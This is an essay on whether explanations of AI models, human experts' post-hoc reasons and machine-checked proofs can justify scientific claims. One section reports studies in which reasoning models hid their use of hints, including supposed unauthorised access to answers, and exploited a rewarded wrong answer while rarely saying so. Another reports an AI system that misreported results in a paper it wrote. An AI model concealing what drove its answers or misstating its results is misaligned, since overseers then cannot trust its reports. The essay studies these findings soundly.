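The two networks that detect whether exactly one of two switches is on could be used to predict when a stairway light is on. Suppose two wires in the wall join the switches. One carries current when only the upper switch is up, and the other when only the lower switch is up. The first network checks for each of these two combinations, as the wiring does. The second, which rules out the case where both switches are up, is just as accurate but works differently. A researcher could describe both networks perfectly. If an electrician cut one of the wires, the light would come on for only one of the two combinations. Someone might expect this from the description of the first network, but not from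 the description of the second.

A scientist who has the first network and believes its explanation will believe something true, but Oh and Jin argue that she is merely lucky. Someone with the second network would have the same grounds for belief (perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation) and would believe something false. They write that if a belief's credentials are equally good when it is false, they can't be what justifies it when it is true.

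This principle is too strict. A weather forecaster has the same excellent record on the days she is wrong, yet that record still justifies believing her on the other days. Oh and Jin themselves accept that reliability can justify believing a model's predictions, even though some will be false. The relevant difference is that people know how often the forecaster is right, but nobody knows how often a reliable network with a faithful explanation works as nature does.

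In principle, researchers could train networks on many systems whose mechanisms they already know, explain the networks, and count how often the explanations matched the mechanisms. If 95% matched, an explanation of a network trained on a new system of the same sort would be good evidence about that system. This would be consistent with Oh and Jin, who list evidence from systems with known structure among the things that scientists can bring in from outside. The outside evidence would then be a general record instead of a separate experiment for each claim.

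The third case is also less damaging than Oh and Jin suggest if the claim is only about what changing the inputs would do. Both networks correctly predict what flipping either switch will do. Likewise, if the chemist's network were right about every possible compound, and it predicted that a compound would stop working without its ring, then the compound really would stop working. She would know that the ring makes a difference, though not whether it tears open the membrane. The same reasoning doesn't work for X-rays, because an X-ray is an effect of the disease, and editing the image does nothing to the patient. In practice, no network is right about every compound, so she would have to make the compound without the ring and test it.

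### Building the structure in

Developers could respond by building the phenomenon's structure into the model. For example, they could require an X-ray network to mark cloudy areas in the lungs and then diagnose from those marks alone. The network could no longer use the patient's position directly, and a faithful explanation of it would describe at least some of the signs that radiologists associate with the disease.

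Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but reply that the developers put the structure there, so the explanation only returns what the developers had assumed. They add that the requirement covers only the main steps. Training still determines how the network recognises a cloudy area, and at that level two networks could again give the same answers in different ways. Developers could specify every detail by hand, but they would then discover nothing from the model.

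This objection is right about where the structure comes from, but it makes the approach sound more circular than it is, because an assumption built into a model can fail. If the restricted network predicts much worse than an unrestricted one, even with plenty of data, then either cloudy areas aren't all that matters or the unrestricted network is using a shortcut. If the restricted network predicts equally well, its developers can then learn things they didn't assume, such as which parts of the lung matter most.

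### Possible explanations and actual ones

Oh and Jin distinguish two ways of reading an explanation of a scientific model. On the *strong* reading, the explanation reveals how the phenomenon works. They reject this reading for any explanation supported only by reliability and faithfulness. On the *weak* reading, the explanation offers a how-possibly explanation, a candidate for scientists to investigate. They accept the weak reading but hold that a description of a network's features becomes a serious hypothesis about nature only once someone connects it with existing theory, finds similar evidence in a better-understood system, or works out how to test it.

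This narrows the position that Oh defended in 2024. In the interplay with expertise and tests, the explanation now contributes only a candidate, and any justification for a claim about mechanism comes from elsewhere. Oh and Jin leave open what counts as good outside evidence, and call this the right question to ask next. They also list the study of pancreas tissue, once Oh's main example of success, among many studies that treat a model as a source of insight into nature. On their view, the accuracy of the study's networks can't support its suggestions about nerves and fat cells.

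An explanation may not need to be faithful to the model to tell us about nature. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) discuss methods that use a network to compress data and then search for an equation that fits the result. The equation may be quite different from what the network computes, yet correctly describe the causes in the domain. Schuster and Boge also recommend checking whether different explanation methods agree about a model, but warn that the methods may all agree and be wrong. Even if the methods were right, their agreement would only clarify what the model does.

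Oh and Jin's argument doesn't depend on the model being opaque. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is perfectly faithful. A readable model that predicted COVID-19 from the angle of a patient's shoulders would pass every test in their second case, and its readers would know exactly what it was doing. Gambhir and colleagues similarly say that models which people can interpret but can't connect to physics are relatively common, because the connection requires information beyond the model's structure. Following Rudin's recommendation would therefore remove doubts about faithfulness, but not doubts about whether the explanation tells us about nature.

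### Whether the standard is too high

Philosophers of science have long known that any set of observations fits more than one theory, which they call *underdetermination*. Oh and Jin's two perfect models are an example, so they might be asking more of AI than anyone asks of ordinary science.

A model's good fit to one set of data probably isn't enough to show that it tells us about nature, since an ordinary theory also needs more than that. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. They relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet the results roughly agreed. That agreement would have been a remarkable coincidence if molecules didn't exist, and this sort of evidence was largely what led physicists who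 had doubted that atoms were real to accept them. A network that has learned to read chest X-rays can't be supported in this way, because it makes no predictions about anything else.

Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine learning models differ from classical ones only in size, and that scientists should ask the same questions of both. This standard seems fair, but the parts of a classical physical theory already have meanings that tie them to other experiments, while a network only sometimes has such ties. Gambhir and colleagues mention that AlphaFold uses the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. Biologists knew this before anyone built AlphaFold, so they have independent reasons to think that this part of its method reflects something real.

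In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan objects to a different standard, which says that a model must resemble its target to teach anyone about it. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks less like him than the original does, but it contains the same information for someone who knows how to invert it back. Likewise, a network's internal calculations may be nothing like the causes of a disease and still inform someone who has the right key for interpreting them. Oh and Jin think this supports their own view, because the key doesn't come with the network. Sullivan acknowledges that scientists may not know the key, and says this might be where opacity starts to become a problem.

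Suppose every compound in the chemist's records that has the ring also has a charged group next to it. From her knowledge of chemistry, she thinks the ring is three times as likely as the charged group to be what kills the bacterium. The network then predicts perfectly on new compounds that all have both features or neither. She would expect this result under either hypothesis, so the odds are still three to one. She may reasonably think the ring is probably responsible, but her reason is her knowledge of chemistry, not the network's score. To change the odds, she needs a compound that has one feature without the other.

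### A class of antibiotics

Wong, Zheng, Valeri and colleagues (2023) carried out something close to this programme on a large scale in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes many hospital infections, and which were toxic to human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results and used them to predict the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds.

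The team then looked for what they called *rationales* in the compounds that the networks rated as effective and not toxic. A search program cut pieces off each molecule to find a smaller part that the network would still rate as active. Compounds that shared such a part formed a possible class of antibiotics. This method has an advantage over a heat map because it runs the network on the part itself, which shows directly that the part is enough for a high rating. It does not show that the part is enough to stop a bacterium.

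The team tested 283 compounds, about one in every 43,000 the networks had rated. The active ones were concentrated in the classes the rationales had picked out. One class worked against strains that resist common antibiotics, including MRSA, and the bacteria did not readily develop resistance to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh.

The networks' ratings alone could have given the team a list of promising compounds. The rationales added a claim about what some of those compounds had in common, which the laboratory tests could have shown to be wrong. If compounds with a shared rationale had been no more likely to be active than those without one, the classes would have been of little use. The results don't by themselves show that the shared part makes the compounds active, since it could be correlated with something else in the molecules,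 but the rationale identifies which part a chemist could alter to find out.

Saveliev and colleagues went further in their study of RNA polymerase. Their equation suggested that DNA methylation was a cause, and they tested this by changing methylation with a drug, though such a drug may well change other things in a cell too. The first tests of the antibiotics showed only which compounds worked.

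Wong and colleagues also investigated how their compounds killed bacteria. Further experiments indicated that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane, which bacteria need in order to make energy. The researchers could not have learned this from the rationales, because the networks were trained on records of whether bacteria grew, and those records contained no measurements of the membrane.

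## Reasons given after the fact by human experts and by language models

A doctor looks at a brain scan, suspects Alzheimer's disease, and only then explains why, just as a heat map is generated after a neural network produces its output. Her colleagues rarely ask her to prove that the explanation describes how she reached her judgement. Several philosophers conclude that critics of post-hoc explanations hold AI to a standard that no human expert could meet. If these philosophers are right, requiring full explanation would exclude much ordinary human expertise from science, as well as neural networks.

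### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) give the best-known version of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, which discusses decisions such as whether to grant bail or a loan. The engineering body IEEE had suggested that AI systems might supply data "illuminating the cognitive processes" behind their conclusions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that judges and loan officers don't supply such data. People rely partly on hunches and first impressions, are often wrong about their own motives, and may sum up months of deliberation in a few sentences. Those sentences mention beliefs and aims, not events in the brain, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should take the same form. They support a legal right to an explanation, but doubt that a description of the system's inner workings would be much use to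 the person receiving it.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to the premises that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for some situations. Ordinary people seem to have one. In three experiments by Bonezzi (2022), participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

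Oh extends the argument to science. Experts develop reliable skills through long experience but cannot explain how those skills work, and other people accept their judgement because of its track record. Oh thinks scientists could accept post-hoc explanations of AI on similar grounds, if the methods reliably lead to knowledge.

Zerilli and colleagues limit their argument to *practical* reason, which concerns what to do, and contrast it with reasons for belief, so extending the argument to science is less simple than it looks. A judge who has to decide on bail this week may need to give only a few sensible sentences of explanation. A chemist who claims that a ring of atoms kills a bacterium is asking other people to believe that claim, and they can wait until she has tested it.

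### How well people know their own reasons

The factual part of the argument has good support. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often don't know what caused their own judgements. In one study, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

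In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

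Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, and all of them said it had helped and the real one had not.

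Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgements by choosing a plausible cause, not by observing the real one. This implies that people will often be right, because the real cause is often noticeable and plausible. A doctor who learned at medical school that certain brain deposits indicate Alzheimer's will cite them, and they may well be what made her think of the disease. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their studies can't show how often experts are wrong. Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one of their studies showed that people did have some access to those processes.

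The stockings study also couldn't identify which individuals the position had influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps reported later, the figure was no more than 26%.

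People defended the faces they had rejected with as much confidence and detail as the faces they had chosen. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed the swap no more than half the time.

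### Chess players who thought they were searching

Choosing a jam takes no training and little depends on it, so Oh relies more on studies of skilled chess players, which Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet summarise in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. They asked players to find the quickest win in a position with two solutions, a well-known five-move sequence called a smothered mate and a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Every player soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the shorter mate, but only 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the least skilled of the three groups, did. When the researchers moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, all of them found the shorter mate. The familiar idea had reduced their performance to that of players about three standard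 deviations weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them.

Bilalić and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. The players who had both solutions available sincerely believed they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the smothered mate.

Experts do give up a first idea when it fails badly enough. Sheridan and Reingold made the familiar move a blunder in a later eye-tracking study, *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), and every expert avoided it. The players in the earlier study were wrong about where they had been looking, but they were right that the smothered mate wins, which anyone can check on a chessboard without asking what a player was thinking.

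### What scientists can ask of one another

Koskinen's (2023) reply, in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, relies on the difference between a good reason for a claim and a true account of the thinking behind it. She accepts that scientists' minds are partly opaque, even to themselves. But she argues that in science the justification of a claim only has to be public, so that others can examine it, and doesn't need to resemble the thinking that produced the claim. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. Other mathematicians could check the idea without knowing how it came to him. When a claim comes from an opaque network, Koskinen says, there may be no such independent justification, only a rough account of how the network reached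 it.

Koskinen also thinks that science depends on trust between people. No member of a large team can check everything the others do, so they trust each other to work carefully and honestly. She distinguishes trust from mere reliance because a colleague can betray someone's trust and be held responsible for it. A scientist who uses an instrument she doesn't understand is trusting the people who built it. Koskinen argues that if even the builders of a network can't fully understand how it reaches its results, nobody can take full responsibility for those results, and scientists rely on the network blindly.

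Human errors are also more familiar. Scientists have methods for catching the usual ones, and historians, for example, question people's recollections before accepting them as evidence. Networks can fail in stranger ways. Koskinen describes a small, colourful printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster, for reasons that are still not entirely clear. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that people and AI models often make different kinds of errors. A method for catching one kind may therefore miss the other.

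Peters (2024) objects in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too demanding. Parents are legally liable for damage their three-year-old does, although nobody fully understands what goes on in the child's brain. Peters thinks developers can take responsibility for a network if they design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He adds that researchers may also be rationalising when they justify their conclusions.

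Koskinen answered that there is "no parity" between the two cases, because someone must be able to explain the criteria for individual classifications on request. In his second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's from a scan. She points to deposits called amyloid plaques and mentions her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. If this is enough, Peters says, a network could in principle do as well by providing a map of the regions that mattered to its diagnosis, details of its training, and its test results. He adds that if her explanation isn't enough because it leaves out what really happened in her mind, nobody can trust any scientist.

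Peters is right that science can't require full transparency. His example also shows how far the parity between the radiologist and the network extends. Plaques are evidence of Alzheimer's because of what researchers have learned about the disease, and they would still be evidence if the radiologist had reacted to something else. A map that highlights the same plaques directs a doctor to the same evidence, even if the network didn't use them. But suppose the radiologist and the map both pick out a faint pattern that nobody has connected with the disease. Other doctors then can't judge whether the pattern is a good reason for the diagnosis, and only the radiologist's and the network's records of accuracy support it.

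The radiologist still has some advantages. Her colleagues can ask her follow-up questions, and their similar training gives them a fair idea of what she is likely to overlook. If she says she always checks for plaques, she can make sure she does so in future. Peters concedes that people can change their later behaviour to match their explanations, whereas developers have to make that change for a network. The radiologist has these advantages even if she is wrong about why she made the first diagnosis.

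### Testing a network more thoroughly than a person

Oh points out that scientists can systematically investigate a network's internal states, so they can check an explanation of the network more rigorously than an expert's account of her own thinking.

The chess experiments illustrate how much easier it is to experiment on a network than on a person. Players who had first seen a position with both a smothered mate and another mate took 78 seconds to find the other mate once the smothered mate was no longer possible. Comparable players who had not seen the first position took 37 seconds. Seeing the first position had changed the players, and the researchers could not undo that. With a network, they could have restored its original state, changed one piece on the board and compared the results. They could also have recorded every intermediate value or switched off part of the network.

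Researchers still can't explain much of what large models compute, but some useful tests don't require them to. Peters suggests masking the features that an explanation highlights and checking whether the model then performs worse, a test much like swapping the letters between X-rays.

This advantage weakens the argument from parity, though Oh cites it as support. People accept a radiologist's account of her reasoning partly because they can do little to test it. Scientists can often test an explanation of a network easily and repeatedly, so they have less excuse for accepting one without testing it. They can reasonably demand more evidence where more is available, even if no human expert could provide as much.

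### Reasons that language models write

Oh's argument leaves out language models, which can give explanations in words. Many of them write out reasoning before they answer. Each word a model writes depends partly on the text before it, so the written steps can help to produce the answer, which a radiologist's later explanation can't do. But the network also does a vast amount of calculation for every word, and there is no guarantee that the text describes the parts that mattered.

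Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with a design much like Nisbett and Wilson's. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, an answer placed in the question's metadata, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint was probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged using it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

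Reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged them, so the models were not leaving them out to save space. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on a harder set of questions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most of the settings.

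These percentages aren't directly comparable with the human ones, because the hints were usually much more obvious than the position of a pair of stockings. But they do show that a scientist can't assume something played no part in a model's answer just because the model didn't mention it. They are weaker evidence about problems that a model can solve only by working through them in writing. A hint lets the model skip that work, but at least part of any long derivation it needs has to appear in the text.

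Another Anthropic paper from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced two parallel paths inside the network. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, the other worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the explanation anyone would expect, like the students who named Tide. It said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human texts, and it had learned to do addition separately.

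### What such an explanation is worth

An author can be wrong about its own reasoning and still give readers an argument they can check. The school method is a false account of how Claude added 36 and 59, but it is a good argument that the answer is 95. Readers who follow the steps can confirm the answer without relying on the model. The same is true of the smothered mate and the plaques.

The explanation is much less useful to someone who wants to know when the model will fail. If she believed that it carried the 1, she would expect mistakes in carrying. But its real weak point might be the estimate, which could be too rough for some sums. She would learn more by testing it on many sums than by asking it how it adds.

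Readers also have to take much of a scientific paper on trust. They can check an argument on the page, but they usually can't see whether the author ran the experiment as described or left out results that didn't fit. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by Chris Lu and colleagues, describes a program that used language models to propose machine learning experiments, run them and write papers about them. One of the program's papers reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower numbers were better on that measure. The paper also misstated which computer chips had run the experiments, a detail the program had no information about.

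Human scientists overstate their results too, but they can lose their reputations and jobs for it, which gives readers some reason to take their word. A model has no career to lose, so Koskinen's point about responsibility matters most here. The people who publish a model's work can take responsibility for it only if they have checked it themselves, by rerunning the code and comparing the reported figures with the logs, including logs of runs the write-up doesn't mention.

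## Whether a verified result must also be understood

Readers can check every step of a complete mathematical proof, so they don't have to trust its author as they do with an experimental paper. An AI system can therefore fully justify a mathematical result by supplying a proof, however opaque the system itself is. In 2026 AI systems did this for several famous problems, and mathematicians came to believe theorems they did not yet understand.

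### What a proof checker does

A *proof checker* is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Here is a complete Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

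```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. It says that p and q are propositions, that h is a proof of "p and q", and that the goal is a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof, which Lean checks like this:

1. Since h proves "p and q", its right half, h.right, proves q.
2. Its left half, h.left, proves p.
3. The rule And.intro combines a proof of one statement with a proof of another, in that order. Here it combines a proof of q with a proof of p, so the result proves "q and p".
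4. This matches the goal, so Lean accepts the proof.

If the author had written h.left before h.right, the result would have been a proof of "p and q". Lean would have rejected it, though any mathematician would have seen what the author meant.

Long proofs work the same way, but they include many steps that people leave out on paper. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from a well-known argument about randomised algorithms. The argument needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. With k = 3, this is false for every n from 2 to 9 and true from 10 onwards. An author would normally ignore such short inputs, but Lean requires a separate argument for them.

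### What a reader still has to trust

Anyone who relies on Lean has to trust its *kernel*, the fairly small part of the program that does the final checking. Programmers have written independent versions of the kernel, so a sceptic can check the same proof with one of those. She should also check that the proof adds no extra assumptions and doesn't use "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap in the proof.

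A more serious risk is that the formal statement may not be the intended theorem. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the answer would be negative. It will therefore accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch likewise says that the issue is incorrectly coded theorems rather than bugs in Lean. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, but this is much less work than checking the proof because it requires reading only the statement and the definitions it depends on.

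AI companies usually publish a proof in ordinary mathematical prose alongside the Lean proof, and people read the prose version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the written proof can be wrong even when the Lean proof is correct. They gave a chatbot a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression is 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

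Bastounis and colleagues found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its estimate by a different route. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs human reviewers. This matters most to readers who want to learn from the proof or reuse one of its steps, because Lean may not have checked the step they read.

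Better translation might help. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that translates a written proof piece by piece and is meant to locate any gap in the argument instead of silently repairing it. So far, the system has been demonstrated on Euclidean geometry.

### Two proofs from November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP and VNP concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. By the new theorem, the permanent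 has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, because the number of operations needed eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of rows as the table grows.

Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author, and the Lean version is about 73,000 lines long. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. Nobody could say in useful detail how either model came up with its proof. But anyone can run the Lean files, and the result doesn't depend on the model's inner workings, just as a theorem doesn't depend on its author's brain. This is the clearest case of Duede's distinction between discovering a claim and justifying it.

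When Anthropic's proof appeared, no mathematician had yet gone through all of it, but experts could soon describe its strategy. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them by *diagonalisation*. This old technique constructs something different from every item on a list by making it differ from the first item in one place, from the second in another, and so on. The computer scientist Aaronson gives a similar account of both companies' proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), "from what little I understand so far", and adds that diagonalisation should explain how they avoid an obstacle known to block many other approaches to such problems.

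The experts also learned that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of the tools from algebraic geometry that researchers had spent years developing to attack a closely related question. Fortnow thinks the proof's methods don't extend to P versus NP, because they can't handle the full power of ordinary computation. Tom Gur of Cambridge was more hopeful. According to Zhang Jiaxin's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), he considered the result far beyond earlier techniques and a powerful tool for studying why some computations are hard, though its range still needed investigation.

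The other proof settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. PSI illustrates the theorem with a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most *d* switches adds its own amount to the reading when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. By the theorem, if the reading varies at all, at least one switch has an effect on it above a certain minimum size. That minimum depends on *d* and on how much the reading varies, but not on the number of switches.

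The chance that a quantum computer will answer "yes" to a question about a string of bits is a dial of this kind, with the bits as switches. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one on most strings by reading influential bits one at a time until the remaining bits hardly matter. So quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

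Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he announced it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case that August, had already written an exposition. They told PSI that the proof combines several lines of earlier research "in a rather magical way".

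Either reason would probably have been enough for Aaronson to believe the theorem. But the readers had also checked the written argument, which Lean had not, and could now explain it to him.

### Whether running a checker is an experiment

Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated proofs that are too long for anyone to check by hand. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than a month. Two years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that their proof had made mathematics an empirical subject.

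Duede and Davey (2024) set out Tymoczko's reasoning in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Someone who believes the four-color theorem because of a computer's output relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Pure reasoning can't establish that premise, because it is about machines. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem, but not *a priori* (by reason alone).

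Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may remember that she proved a certain lemma that morning. She goes on from the reasoning she remembers, without first testing her memory and inferring that the lemma is probably true, and she is entitled to do so unless she has grounds to doubt her memory. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning and they knew what it was doing at every stage. They didn't need to prove beforehand that the machine was working properly, though they would have had to give up their belief if they had learned that it was faulty.

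Duede and Davey accept this account and argue that it doesn't cover neural networks. Suppose a network learned to recognise which maps need only four colours and never made a mistake in testing. If it then approved all 1,834 cases, nobody could say what method it had used, so it would not have done the mathematician's reasoning for her. Burge compared such a source to a genius whose explanations no one can follow. A good record gives people some reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey don't think it gives them mathematical knowledge.

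A record of success is often poor evidence in mathematics. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n greater than 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. This is true for every n from 2 to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257. Testing a network on a million cases could easily miss an exception like that.

Duede and Davey propose attaching a proof checker. If the network produces a formal proof and it passes a checker whose workings people understand, they can know the theorem *a priori*, even if nobody understands the network and the proof is too long for anyone to read. This position fits the proofs of November 2026 well, though the understanding it requires was easier for Appel and Haken, who knew their own program. Many mathematicians who rely on Lean have never examined its kernel and depend on the people who have.

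Tymoczko and Burge disagreed about what kind of knowledge a computer can provide, but both thought that Appel and Haken's program had provided knowledge. A journal editor can accept a proof that Lean has checked without settling their disagreement. But she does need to know whether a network's track record could replace the proof. Duede and Davey's answer to that is much stricter than Durán's would be for a prediction in medicine.

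### Checking every step without understanding

When Fortnow started graduate school in 1985, his adviser Michael Sipser gave him a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

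In 1985 Fortnow checked the proof by hand, roughly as Lean would, so he had excellent grounds for believing the theorem. But he didn't understand why it was true well enough to explain it to someone else or use the idea on another problem. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted their authors and readers. The gap between verifying a result and understanding it predates AI, but AI may widen it a great deal. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). If a small team of experts needed a month to understand each solution, it would need 31 years to understand them all.

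The value of knowing only whether a claim is true depends on what people already believed. Most researchers had never expected the quantum speedups that the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem rules out, so learning only that the theorem was true would have changed few minds. The proof's methods are probably more useful to them. By contrast, many experts were extremely confident that two matrices, or tables of numbers, with *n* rows and columns could be multiplied in only slightly more than *n*² steps, compared with about *n*³ by the school method. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so researchers can stop looking for a method close to *n*². *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the shock of learning the answer, which people could appreciate before they understood the proof.

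AI may also help people understand its results. Fortnow thinks Claude writes up proofs better than the OpenAI model that found many of them, and he points out that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. Gasarch expects that people will produce readable and enlightening accounts, though he repeats that this will take time.

### The case for requiring understanding

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that science would lose something essential if nobody could explain its results. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on AI's current faults. They say that one indispensable aim of science is *durable collective human understanding*, meaning a community's shared grasp of "how and why the world works", which its members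 show by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. No one person needs to understand everything, but the understanding has to exist among humans and be passed on to new researchers.

They give three reasons why this matters:

- *Intrinsic value.* Understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge that comes with it.
- *Practical value.* People who understand a system can anticipate its failures, diagnose them and correct them. An AI that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in a new field, and people need some way to check it that doesn't depend entirely on AI.
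- *Collective self-determination.* A society governs its affairs only if it can decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

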